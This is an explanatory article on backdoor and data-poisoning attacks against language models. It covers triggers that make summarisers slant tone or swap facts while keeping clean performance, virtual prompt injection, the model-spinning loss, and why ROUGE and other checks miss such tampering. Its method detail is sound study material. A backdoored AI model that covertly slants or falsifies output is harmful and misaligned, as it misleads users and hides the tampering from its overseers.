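# Backdoor attacks that slant generated text or plant factual errors in summaries

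## What is a backdoor in a system that writes text?

A backdoor in a language model is hidden behaviour that someone has trained or built into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, phrase or topic. Language models produce text piece by piece, each time predicting what should come next, and people use them to summarise articles, draft stories and answer open questions. A backdoored model does these jobs about as well as an untampered one unless the trigger is present, in which case it does what the attacker chose. Researchers have built backdoors that tilt the tone of a text for or against a subject, and others that plant factual errors in summaries.

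An invented news item shows the difference between those two aims:

> The council of Harrow Bay voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to spend £2.4 million on repairing the town's sea wall. Mayor Ines Calder, who proposed the plan, said work would begin in March. Two councillors objected that the money would come out of the library budget.

A correct summary might read: "Harrow Bay's council backed Mayor Ines Calder's £2.4 million plan to repair the sea wall, by 7 votes to 4." A summary with a negative slant might read: "Mayor Ines Calder pushed a costly sea wall plan through a split council, over protests that libraries would pay for it." A summary with a factual error might match the correct one except for the cost, given as £24 million instead of £2.4 million.

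Nothing in the article flatly contradicts the slanted version. The vote was split, two councillors did object, and whether £2.4 million is costly is a matter of opinion. The slant comes from the verb "pushed" and from what the sentence leaves out. A slant is a shift in the sentiment or point of view of a text, and it may leave the individual facts correct. A fact swap replaces a specific name, place, number or stated opinion with a wrong one. *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025), which includes an experiment on planting errors in news summaries, uses nearly the same list: people, locations, numbers and opinions. Opinions are harder to classify. A summary saying that the two councillors "welcomed" the plan would contain a fact swap, because the article reports that they objected, whereas calling the plan costly is slant. Anyone with the article open can spot the wrong figure of £24 million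 in seconds, but checking the facts one by one would not reveal the slant in "pushed".

### Where manipulated examples enter

Most text generators go through at least two stages of training. In pre-training, a model processes a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and learns to predict the next word or fill in missing ones. A model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion words and word pieces, according to an estimate cited in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terms and attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In fine-tuning, developers then train the model on a much smaller set of examples for a particular job. For a summariser, each example is an article paired with a summary. Instruction tuning, the kind of fine-tuning that produces assistants, uses requests paired with good responses.

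Data poisoning means adding manipulated examples to a model's training data, and it can happen at any stage of training. *Simulate and Eliminate* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers who scrape the web for pre-training text may pick up pages that an attacker put there. Manipulated fine-tuning examples may come from a public dataset or from hired annotators. An attacker with more access can instead alter the training procedure or the finished model.

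Poisoning works because training treats every example alike. Li and colleagues write the training set as a clean part $C$ and a poisoned part $P$, and the model learns from both by minimising one quantity:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,C\,\cup\,P} \log \Pr(y \mid x;\theta)$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is the output paired with it, and $\theta$ are the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The sum falls as the model assigns more probability to the paired outputs, whoever wrote them. Suppose that the poisoned pairs all mention Mayor Calder and the clean pairs do not. The model can then fit both parts of the sum by writing one way when her name appears and another way when it does not, and ordinary training will push it to do so.

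The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are manipulated. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) poisoned 520 of about 52,000 examples, a rate of 1%. Lower rates can be enough. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) reports attacks at rates from 0.01% to 10% on models that describe computer code in plain language. The attack never worked at 0.01%, but at 0.1% it succeeded on more than 80% of triggered inputs in most of the experiments.

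### One model, two behaviours

Yan and colleagues define their version of a backdoored model $M$ by cases:

$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{response to } x \text{ with } p \text{ added}, & \text{if } x \in X_t \\ \text{response to } x, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$X_t$ is the set of requests that fit the trigger, such as all requests that involve a certain politician. The attacker's instruction $p$ might be "describe Mayor Calder negatively". A user who asks for a summary of the sea wall story then gets the summary that an ordinary model would write if the user had added that instruction. The attack is called virtual prompt injection because nobody typed the instruction. Other backdoors replace the first line of the formula with some other behaviour and keep the second. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) gives the general form, in which the model shows the attacker's behaviour only on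 triggered inputs and keeps its performance on clean ones. The attacker needs both properties, since a summariser that disparaged everybody would soon lose its users.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a very small example. Khilar fine-tuned small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and says they think it is Quito, such a model answers Lima. Khilar then poisoned part of the training data so that the phrase "Quartz ledger:" at the start of a question makes the model agree with the user's guess. Without the phrase, the models still answered about 88% of test questions correctly, as they had before.

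Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose this, because a tester would have to type the phrase by chance. One of Khilar's models has a vocabulary of 49,152 word pieces, and "Quartz ledger:" takes up four of them. There are roughly six billion billion possible phrases of that length.

### What can serve as a trigger

"Quartz ledger:" is a fixed-string trigger, an exact sequence of characters that the attacker chose because it hardly ever appears by accident. Li and colleagues used "Current year 2023" in the same way, to make a model open its reply with an insult. A fixed string has the weakness that somebody has to put it into the input. A summariser that slanted its summaries only of articles containing "Quartz ledger:" would mislead almost no one unless the attacker could also influence the text of the articles.

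A semantic trigger is a word or topic that occurs naturally in ordinary inputs, such as a politician's name, a company or abortion, so the attacker doesn't need to alter the input. If the trigger is Mayor Calder's name, any local newspaper article that mentions the mayor by name can unintentionally activate the backdoor. *ConfGuard* (2025) distinguishes attacks by who supplies the trigger. When attackers supply it, the paper considers the model provider the victim. If users supply it by typing common words, they are the victims, and the likely purpose is propaganda or misinformation. Attacks that slant summaries and answers mostly use semantic triggers.

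Researchers use the term "backdoor" loosely. Yan and colleagues say in a footnote that their attack is, strictly speaking, "targeted poisoning", but they call it a backdoor because a defined trigger sets off the misbehaviour. Vassilev and colleagues also use the category of targeted poisoning for a model that summarises wrongly when a trigger word appears. The mechanism is the same under either name, and "backdoor" covers both here.

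A trigger can also be an ordinary request about the form of the answer. *Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!* (He, Jiang and colleagues, AAAI 2025) tested requests for a limited length, a set number of sentences or paragraphs, a reply in French, and the active voice. People often make such requests, especially when they want a summary, and the requests contain no odd word for a filter to detect. With a length limit as the trigger and 5% of the training data poisoned, three models complied with between 84% and 94% of harmful requests that they should have refused. Without the length limit, the figure stayed below 4%. The experiments tested harmful requests and attacks that degrade a model's reasoning and writing, so they don't yet show that a length limit can trigger a slant or a fact swap.

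*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* notes that writing style and sentence structure can also be triggers. Subtler triggers seem harder to train into a model. In *Backdoors in Code Summarizers*, fixed triggers usually succeeded more often at a given poisoning rate than triggers generated from a grammar, which in turn did better than triggers written by a language model. The paper suggests this is because less varied triggers are easier for a model to learn. However, all of those triggers were inserted into code, and a famous name used as a trigger would vary very little.

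### Why a summary differs from a label

Backdoor research began with classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. In the first such attack, in 2017, a small patch on an image made the model assign the wrong category. A backdoor in a classifier can only affect the output by changing the label, which makes the model wrong. If a film review is negative, for example, "negative" is the only right label, and anyone who knows that can see the error.

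Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, point out that this conflict need not arise in text generation. An article has many acceptable summaries. Two competent journalists would summarise the Harrow Bay vote differently, and neither need be wrong. A backdoor can therefore change which of the acceptable outputs the model favours. The paper calls this model spinning, in which the output meets a second goal, such as positive sentiment, while the model still does its main job. Spinning is impossible when a task has only one correct output. The paper's example is part-of-speech tagging, which marks each word as a noun, a verb and so on.

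This argument depends on what counts as "acceptable". Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov include biased summaries, and they require only that an output be plausible for its topic and context, even if it is false. An editor at the Harrow Bay paper might well reject "pushed a costly sea wall plan" as unfair. But the editor could not point to a wrong fact, only to a choice of wording and emphasis, and careful human writers make such choices in every summary.

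A fact swap makes the summary wrong, since no acceptable summary of the article puts the cost at £24 million. In this respect it is closer to the old classifier attacks than to a slant, because there is a right answer and the backdoor makes the model miss it. Readers could catch the error by checking the article, but they ask for summaries so that they don't have to read it, and this protects the attacker.

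### Errors, trigger-free poisoning and hidden instructions

An untampered model could also have written £24 million. Language models make mistakes, and Vassilev and colleagues exclude plain inaccuracy from the study of attacks, so one wrong summary is no evidence of a backdoor. Better evidence would be errors that cluster on articles about one person and vanish when a tester replaces that person's name with another. A pattern of slant still calls for caution, because models pick up attitudes from their training text without anyone planting them. When Yan and colleagues tested the untampered version of Alpaca, a small open assistant model, 10% of its answers on abortion and 6% of its answers about the company OpenAI were negative in tone. Unlike a bias of this sort, a backdoor is put there on purpose, and the outputs alone may not show whether that happened.

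Trigger-free poisoning deliberately changes a model's behaviour on all inputs of a task. In *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2024) fine-tuned three summarisers on 2,000 examples each, after replacing between 50 and 1,000 of the summaries with versions of the opposite sentiment. The models changed slightly at a poisoning rate of 5%, and by 30% all three were strongly skewed, whatever the article was about. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) added factual distortion, meaning altered names or figures, as a separate aim. They argue that fine-tuning is the vulnerable stage because its datasets are small and each example strongly influences the model.

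A poisoning rate means little without the size of the dataset. The gap between a rate of 30% and the 1% that Yan and colleagues used in their main backdoor experiments is partly due to dataset size, since 30% of 2,000 is 600 examples and their 1% was 520. Even 52 poisoned examples, a rate of 0.1%, raised the share of negative answers about Joe Biden from 0% to 40%. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ.

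*Lethe* (2025) uses the misleading term "triggerless" for backdoors that respond to a meaning, a topic or a sentence structure. These backdoors have semantic or structural triggers and are unrelated to trigger-free poisoning.

Finally, backdoors can be confused with indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model will read. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a line in a web page can affect the model as if the user had typed it. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have used this method to produce arbitrarily wrong summaries. A hidden line in the online version of the Harrow Bay story, telling any model to give the cost as £24 million, could produce the same false summary as a backdoor. But the fault would be in the page, and the same model would get the figure right if the line were removed.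 A backdoored model makes the error even though the page is clean, and an accurate report of the vote from any other newspaper would trigger the same error. Virtual prompt injection, despite its name, is a backdoor, because its instruction is never in the input.

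## How do researchers measure whether the manipulation worked?

Most studies report at least two numbers, one for each property an attacker needs. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Clean performance is how well the tampered model does its normal task without the trigger. Some studies add the false activation rate, the share of inputs without the trigger on which the attacker's behaviour appears. *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports all three for models that summarise computer code.

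Even a low rate of false activation can produce many false activations, because most articles don't contain the trigger. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 news articles mention Mayor Calder, and that a tampered summariser slants 1% of its summaries of the other 99,900. It then produces 999 slanted summaries of articles that don't mention her, against at most 100 of articles that do, so somebody would probably notice the tampering.

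### The untampered model as a yardstick

The attack on code summarisers aimed at one fixed sentence, and Wang and colleagues chose the task partly because an untampered model would almost never write the attacker's sentence by chance. A success rate of 80% therefore means that the backdoor caused nearly all of those 80 points. Slant is different, because untampered models write positive and negative summaries all the time. These invented figures show the problem:

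| Share of summaries with a positive tone | Untampered model | Tampered model |
|---|---|---|
| Articles that mention Calder | 41% | 65% |
| Other articles | 38% | 39% |

The effect of the backdoor is 65 − 41 = 24 points, because 41% of the summaries would have been positive without it. A paper could report the full 65% as its success rate, which would overstate the effect. The bottom row shows a false activation of about 1 point. Comparing articles with and without the trigger in the tampered model alone would give 65 − 39 = 26 points. This is slightly too high, because articles about Calder were already a little more likely to get positive summaries before the tampering. With a semantic trigger, this existing difference can be large, since the triggered articles are about a different subject from the rest.

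The starting level also limits how much an attack can achieve. If 90% of summaries about a popular footballer are already positive, an attack can raise that share by at most 10 percentage points. The margin of error depends on the sample size. With 100 articles per model, treated as independent samples, the 24-point effect has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points, which falls to about 4 points with 1,000 articles.

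### Who decides that a summary is positive?

Researchers usually measure whether the manipulation worked with a sentiment classifier, a model trained on texts that people have labelled positive or negative. Classifiers are cheap to run and give the same text the same score every time. However, an ordinary sentiment classifier scores overall mood, which may differ from how the text portrays a particular person. A neutral report of a fatal flood will tend to score as negative. "Calder's critics offered only petty complaints" is full of negative words but favours Calder.

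Researchers can use a general-purpose language model as a judge, asking it a specific question about a text, such as whether a summary is favourable to the mayor. Its answer may depend on how they word the question. Human ratings are the most direct test of what readers would notice, but raters are slow and often disagree, so studies tend to use them to check a sample of the automatic grades. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) used a judge to decide whether reviews of scientific papers had spotted planted errors, then re-marked 63 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 92% of them. Agreement on tone would probably be lower, because tone is more subjective than a planted error.

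Grading errors distort the measured effect in a predictable way. Let $p$ be the true share of positive summaries, $s$ the share of those that the classifier marks as positive, and $f$ the share of the remaining summaries that it wrongly marks as positive. Then

$$\text{measured share} = s\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad \text{measured effect} = (s-f)\,(p_{\text{tampered}} - p_{\text{untampered}})$$

With $s = 0.85$ and $f = 0.10$, a true effect of 32 points is measured as 24. An imperfect classifier therefore understates the attack's effect if it makes errors at the same rates on both models.

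That proviso fails if the attacker trained the model against the classifier that later grades it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's spinning method uses a classifier's score during training, so the model can learn to raise the score with words that the classifier rates as more positive than a human reader would. Suppose that the true share of positive summaries stays at 41% and training only raises $f$, from 0.10 to 0.51. The measured share then climbs from 41% to 65%. This produces the whole 24-point effect in the table, although no summary has become more positive to a human reader. Grading with a second classifier, trained on different data, is only a partial precaution, because two classifiers trained on similar film reviews may overrate the same words.

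### Why ROUGE can prefer the false summary

For summaries, the usual measure of clean performance is ROUGE, which counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written reference. In its simplest form,

$$\text{ROUGE-}n = \frac{\text{sequences of } n \text{ words shared with the reference}}{\text{sequences of } n \text{ words in the reference}}$$

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Many papers combine two versions of the score, one divided by the length of the reference summary and the other by the length of the model's summary. The two versions are equal when both summaries are the same length.

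Take this 20-word reference for the Harrow Bay story:

> Harrow Bay council voted on Tuesday to spend £2.4 million repairing the sea wall, a plan proposed by Mayor Calder.

A fact swap changes "£2.4" to "£24" and nothing else. A slanted version changes "spend" to "squander" and "proposed" to "pushed". A faithful paraphrase, also of 20 words, might be:

> Mayor Calder won approval from Harrow Bay councillors on Tuesday for £2.4 million of repairs to the town's sea wall.

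Counting each sum as one word and requiring exact matches gives these scores:

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact swap | 19/20 = 0.95 | 17/19 = 0.89 | 19/20 = 0.95 |
| Slanted version | 18/20 = 0.90 | 15/19 = 0.79 | 18/20 = 0.90 |
| Faithful paraphrase | 12/20 = 0.60 | 5/19 = 0.26 | 9/20 = 0.45 |

Swapping the number removes two matching word pairs, because the number has a word on each side. The paraphrase loses far more pairs, although everything in it is true. ROUGE scores the false summary highest of the three and the accurate paraphrase lowest.

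*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) makes the same point with two answers about the Apollo 11 mission, where a false near-copy outscores a correct paraphrase. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) measured the effect by having GPT-4o put a factual error into every sentence of a set of human-written film summaries, replacing as few words as possible. ROUGE-L against the originals fell only from 100 to 81.6, while the paper's own factuality score, which checks claims against the story, fell from 95.4 to 40.8.

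Length can also distort ROUGE scores. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives the example of a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference answer is "1813", and a model replies with a 12-word sentence that gives the author and the year. Only one of the 12 words matches, so the combined score is about 0.15.

ROUGE is still useful for measuring clean performance. If an untampered summariser scores 0.55 on clean articles and the tampered one scores 0.35, the tampered one has a serious problem. But equal scores don't show that both models are equally truthful.

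### What perplexity does and does not show

When the task is to continue a text, there is no single reference to compare with, and researchers often use perplexity instead. For a text of $N$ word pieces $w_1, \dots, w_N$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \Pr(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

A model that gave every correct next piece of text a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. *Forcing Generative Models to Degenerate Ones* (Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues, 2023) reports that an untampered GPT-2, a small model that continues text, had a perplexity of about 25.7 on Wikipedia articles after fine-tuning, roughly equivalent to choosing among 26 equally likely pieces each time. A sharp rise in this figure after tampering would mean the model had become worse at predicting ordinary text.

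Researchers also use one model's perplexity to judge how natural another model's output is. A low value means that the text is predictable, which is often a sign of fluency but has little to do with truth. Suppose that a summary has 30 word pieces and a perplexity of 25, and that a correct figure is swapped for a wrong one that is half as probable. The perplexity rises by a factor of $2^{1/30}$, to about 25.6. If the wrong figure is more common in news stories than the correct one, the perplexity falls.

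The same limit appears with triggers. In a later paper, *Turning Generative Models Degenerate*, Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues (2024) used perplexity to filter poisoned examples out of a set of US Congressional bills and their summaries. The filter found 60% to 70% of them when the trigger was a repeated nonsense string, but fewer than 10% when it was ordinary sentences about Mars.

### Counting the attacker's own phrases

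These two papers also proposed new measures, because Jiang and colleagues thought the existing ones didn't fit generated text. In classification, a tester can count how many labels the trigger flips, but a summary has no label. An earlier study of text completion had counted toxic outputs, which only works if the attacker wants toxic text. Other researchers had measured the word overlap between the model's output and the attacker's desired output.

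Jiang and colleagues constructed examples in which word overlap gives failed attacks higher scores than a successful one. In one, the attacker wants the model to put "The following news is fake:" in front of an otherwise normal summary. The normal summary has 17 words and the attacker's version has 22. If the attack fails and the model writes the normal summary, all 17 words match the attacker's version, and the combined ROUGE-1 score is 0.87. An attack meant to replace every number in a summary scores 0.91 when it fails. In a third example, a model finishes the sentence it was given, as a text-completion model should, and then adds the attacker's eight-word sentence in full. The attack succeeded, but the 24 words of ordinary completion lower the score to 0.4.

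Their alternative, Target Match, ignores everything except a list $T$ of phrases taken from the output the attacker wants:

$$\text{Target Match}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\mathbf{1}\{t \text{ appears in } M(x)\}$$

Here $D$ is a set of test inputs, $M(x)$ is the model's output on input $x$, and the last term is 1 if the phrase appears and 0 if it doesn't. An output that contains 9 of 12 listed phrases scores 0.75. A high average on triggered inputs means the attack works. The same formula measures false activation on clean inputs, which clean ROUGE can miss. A model that adds "The following news is fake:" to summaries of ordinary articles still scores 0.87 on ROUGE-1 in the first example, but its Target Match is 1.

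In the 2023 experiments, Jiang and colleagues made the phrases easy to count by choosing, as the attacker's output, a passage about a medical condition with 12 technical terms that hardly ever occur in news or legislation. When they retrained all the parameters of a small summariser and put the trigger at the start of the article, poisoning 1% of the examples was enough for a successful attack. Attacks on text completion needed at least 5%. Clean Target Match in the summarisers rose by no more than 0.02 as the poisoning rate rose to 10%.

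Ordinary ROUGE, which measures word overlap, works well when the attacker wants one fixed text that looks nothing like a normal summary. In one of their experiments, 10% of the legislative examples were poisoned, and the summariser reproduced the medical passage so exactly on triggered bills that its ROUGE score against that passage was 1.0. On clean inputs, its ROUGE-1 was 0.550, compared with 0.546 for an untampered model.

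Attacks that slant or falsify summaries rarely have such a target. Target Match needs phrases that the attacker's desired outputs share. "£24 million" would work for the Harrow Bay story, but not for a backdoor that changes a different figure in every article. Slanted outputs may share no phrases, since a model can disparage Calder with "pushed", "forced through" or a selective omission.

### Checking a summary against its source

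Automatic factual-consistency checkers compare a summary with the article instead of with a reference summary or a list of phrases. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) describes several designs. Entailment checkers use a model trained to detect whether one text follows from another. Question-answering checkers generate questions from the summary and compare the summary's answers with the article's. Others prompt a language model for a score.

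For long articles, the method that Mujahid and colleagues tested finds the source passages most similar to each summary sentence, scores the sentence against each passage and keeps the highest score. It then averages these scores across the summary, which can hide a single swapped fact. If four sentences score 0.95 and the false one scores 0.10, the summary still gets 0.78. All six checkers in their tests also changed their scores to some degree when GPT-4o reworded summaries without changing the meaning, and several did badly with negations that were logically equivalent to the original.

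A checker does need the source. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave three language-model judges the same claims with and without the documents behind them. They scored the judges by balanced accuracy, which *HalluGuard* (2025) defines as

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

The first fraction is the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, and the second is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Both ranges are narrow, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. On news summaries, judges given only a correct human-written summary instead of the article did no better than judges given nothing to compare with.

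*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best checkers averaged about 79.5% across the 11 human-labelled datasets in LLM-AggreFact. Hobbs and Hinson work for the company that makes one of the two leading systems. Checkers do worse on news. On summaries of CNN articles, the company's system scored 76.5%, but the six other systems with the highest averages scored between 63.9% and 67.8%, below the 68.1% scored by the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

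Other tests give higher figures. In *DocScope* (2026), GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each agreed with human labels on about 91% of factual-consistency judgements about long documents. This is plain accuracy on different material, so it isn't directly comparable to the 79.5%. The human annotators' majority agreement rate was 92%, which leaves little room for a judge to score higher.

### How well checkers catch changed names and numbers

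The LLM-AggreFact scores cover all kinds of unsupported claims, and a fact swap may be easier to catch than most. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) planted errors in answers about company filings and asked a language model to find them. The model missed 6.8% of wrong numbers, 11.1% of wrong dates, 17.6% of wrong names and 38.2% of cases of faulty reasoning. Within several categories, the answers it missed tended to differ more from the correct one than those it caught. The paper's improved detector did better, but it was instructed to compare the answer with the correct one, which a checker would not normally have.

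Name swaps were also fairly easy to spot in *PlainQAFact* (2025), a test on plain-language summaries of biomedical research. Its checker had an area under the curve of 90.2%, so it would score a randomly chosen true summary above a randomly chosen swapped one about nine times in ten.

Naming the type of error is harder. In Bai, Si and colleagues' *InFi-Check* (2026), GPT-5 gave the correct label to 57% of wrong-name errors, o3 to 62% and GPT-4o to 76%. A model trained on errors made by the same procedure as the test set scored above 90%. A model could detect that a sentence was false and still choose the wrong label, so these figures are not detection rates.

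How well a model detects planted errors depends heavily on how researchers word the request. Alharbi changed numbers in the abstracts or introductions of machine-learning papers so that they contradicted the results, then asked two open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 for an ordinary review. Given the text without the figures, one model noticed 1% of the changes and the other 36%. Across all the kinds of planted error, adding an instruction to cross-check claims raised detection from 12% to 22%. A dedicated checker always has such an instruction, so it should do better, but researchers who only ask a model to assess a summary's general quality may learn very little about whether its numbers are right.

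A checker's errors affect the measured success rate, just as a sentiment classifier's do. Two commercial models that Hobbs and Hinson tested accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. In the earlier formula, $s = 0.67$ and $f = 0.11$, so a backdoor that falsified an extra 50 summaries in every 100 would appear to falsify an extra 28. Researchers measuring fact swaps also need the comparison with an untampered model, because models add unsupported claims even without an attacker. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard on which the newest models from four leading companies did so in between 6.5% and 19.2% of their summaries.

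## How can a model slant its summaries and still score well on accuracy?

Two good summaries of the same news story may have fewer than half their words in common, so a summariser can vary what it writes a lot before its ROUGE score falls. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's model spinning attack exploits this. They trained a summariser on BBC news so that one chosen word in an article raised the share of positive summaries from 41.2% to 65.3%. Its ROUGE-1 score fell only from 41.7 to 40.2 on a scale from 0 to 100.

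They use the phrase "propaganda-as-a-service" for what this might allow. An attacker picks a subject and a slant, and trains a model on demand to apply the slant whenever the subject comes up. By propaganda they mean biased speech, whether true or false, but they exclude propaganda that works through techniques of argument.

### Training without slanted examples

Suppose an attacker wants flattering summaries of every article that mentions Mayor Calder. Ordinary data poisoning would need a large and varied set of articles about her, each paired with a flattering summary. An attacker promoting a well-known cause may already have partisan writing to train on, but none exists for a new politician or product, so the attacker would have to write the summaries by hand. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that automating this step would be circular, because it would require a machine that writes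 flattering summaries, which is what the attacker is trying to build.

Earlier backdoors in text generators made the model produce a fixed phrase, which works for any article because it doesn't depend on what the article says. A slanted summary, however, has to be about the article's subject, whether that is the sea wall vote or Calder's holiday.

Model spinning needs no slanted summaries in the training data because it uses a classifier's score instead. It's much easier to recognise a flattering summary than to write one, and sentiment classifiers already do the recognising automatically. The summariser trains on ordinary articles and summaries, with an added penalty whenever a classifier rates its summary of a triggered article as negative. However, the attacker has to control the training process, which requires much more access than slipping examples into a dataset.

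### How the classifier's score reaches the summariser

At each position in the summary, a summariser gives a probability to every word piece in its vocabulary, and a separate step then picks one. This picking step is an obstacle for the attacker. Training makes tiny changes to the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. But a tiny change to the probabilities usually leaves the picked words unchanged, so the classifier's score stays the same and doesn't show which direction to change the parameters in.

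Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov skip the picking step during training. A classifier represents each word piece $w$ as a list of numbers, $E(w)$, called an embedding. They pass it a "pseudo-word" for each position $i$, which is an average of all the embeddings, weighted by the summariser's probabilities $p_i(w)$:

$$\text{pseudo-word}_i = \sum_{w} p_i(w)\,E(w)$$

In a summary of the Harrow Bay story, the summariser might give the word after "Mayor Calder" a probability of 0.6 for "proposed", 0.3 for "pushed" and 0.1 for "championed". For simplicity, suppose each embedding is a single number for how positive the word sounds, with 0 for "proposed", −1 for "pushed" and +1 for "championed". The pseudo-word is then 0 − 0.3 + 0.1 = −0.2. If the summariser moves a probability of 0.1 from "pushed" to "championed", the pseudo-word rises to 0, although "proposed" is still the likeliest word. The classifier's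 score can therefore change with small shifts in probability, and training can trace that change back to the parameters that caused it. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers. The classifier also processes the whole summary at once, so the same verb can count differently in different sentences.

Training changes only the summariser and leaves the classifier frozen. Otherwise, the easiest way to get good scores would be to make the classifier rate everything as positive.

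The method shifts probability among all the words the summariser might use, rather than inserting particular ones. Most of that probability is already on words that fit the article, so the result can read like a normal summary.

### Four goals in one loss

For each training article $x$ and its human-written summary $y$, the method finds a name that appears in both and replaces it with the trigger, which gives the modified copies $x^*$ and $\tilde{y}$. If only the article is changed, the summariser learns the slant but also learns never to mention the trigger, so summaries meant to flatter Calder would not name Calder.

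The loss then combines two kinds of penalty. $L_{\text{sum}}$ is the usual one for summaries and is low when the model gives the human-written summary a high probability. $L_{\text{tone}}$ is low when the frozen classifier gives the model's output a chosen label. With $z$ for the label the attacker wants, such as "positive", and $\bar{z}$ for its opposite,

$$\ell = \alpha L_{\text{sum}}(x,y) + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{tone}}(x^*,z) + \frac{1}{c}\Big(\alpha L_{\text{sum}}(x^*,\tilde{y}) + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{tone}}(x,\bar{z})\Big)$$

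| Part of the loss | What makes it fall |
|---|---|
| $L_{\text{sum}}(x,y)$ | Ordinary articles get summaries close to the human-written ones |
| $L_{\text{tone}}(x^*,z)$ | Articles with the trigger get positive summaries |
| $L_{\text{sum}}(x^*,\tilde{y})$ | Articles with the trigger still get summaries close to the human-written ones |
| $L_{\text{tone}}(x,\bar{z})$ | Ordinary articles get negative summaries |

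$\alpha$ sets the balance between summarising and slanting, and $c$ weakens the last two parts. One of those parts keeps triggered summaries on topic, and the other stops the slant from spreading to summaries without the trigger.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried removing both safeguards. At least 99.5% of the triggered summaries were then classified as positive, but their ROUGE-1 never exceeded 1.8, meaning they shared almost no words with the human-written summaries. In one run with the safeguards at full strength, 43.1% of triggered summaries were positive, barely more than the untampered model's 41.2%, while the share for ordinary articles dropped to 21.7%. The successful attack lies between these extremes, and an existing algorithm for balancing competing goals found a suitable $\alpha$ automatically.

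The safeguard in the table's last row is flawed because it pushes the model toward the opposite tone on ordinary articles instead of leaving their tone alone. On some material, this shifted the tone more than the attack itself did.

### What happened on BBC news

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov ran their main experiments on BART-base, a summariser with 140 million parameters, and XSum, a collection of BBC articles with short summaries. They used 204,045 articles for training and 11,332 for testing. The default trigger was the word "Bolshevik". Besides positive and negative sentiment, they tried four goals: general toxicity, insults, support for the idea of "success", and support for the idea of "disaster". For the last two, they used a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another. The first three numeric columns give the percentage of summaries with the chosen quality.

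| Chosen slant | Untampered model | Tampered, no trigger | Tampered, with trigger | ROUGE-1 with trigger (untampered: 41.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 41.2 | 40.3 | 65.3 | 40.2 |
| Negative | 58.8 | 58.8 | 73.6 | 41.2 |
| Toxic | 31.3 | 31.3 | 48.9 | 40.3 |
| Insulting | 8.4 | 9.3 | 21.4 | 38.0 |
| "Success" | 14.6 | 15.0 | 43.4 | 38.8 |
| "Disaster" | 9.3 | 8.0 | 47.6 | 37.8 |

The attack raised the share of positive summaries by 24.1 points and the share of negative ones by only 14.8, mostly because the starting levels differed. News tends to be negative, and 58.8% of the untampered summaries already were. The attack turned about 41% of the summaries that weren't already positive, and about 36% of those that weren't already negative. Negative slant also lowered ROUGE the least, by half a point. The "disaster" slant had the largest gain, 38.3 points, and lowered ROUGE the most.

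In the toxicity row, the classifier labeled 31.3% of the untampered BBC summaries toxic, although they contain very little abuse. It probably counted reports of violence as toxic, or its threshold was too low. Either way, the rise to 48.9% doesn't mean that nearly half the summaries were abusive.

All these percentages come from the same classifiers that guided the training, so they may overstate the gain. The sentiment classifier was trained on Yelp reviews of businesses, which are very different from BBC news.

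Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov replaced a name in ordinary test articles with the trigger, then ran both the tampered and the untampered model on the result. One strength of this design is that the article's subject stays the same, so a difference in tone can't come from the good or bad news in which the trigger usually appears. But an article about a lion with one name replaced by "Bolshevik" is still about a lion. The results show that the word changes the tone, but not how the model would summarize a real article about the attacker's subject.

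### The escaped lion

One test article reports that a three-year-old lion has left the Karoo National Park in South Africa, apparently through a hole under the fence. It also mentions that a lion at another park, near Johannesburg, killed an American tourist the week before. The human-written summary says that rangers are looking for a lion that escaped from a wildlife park in the Western Cape.

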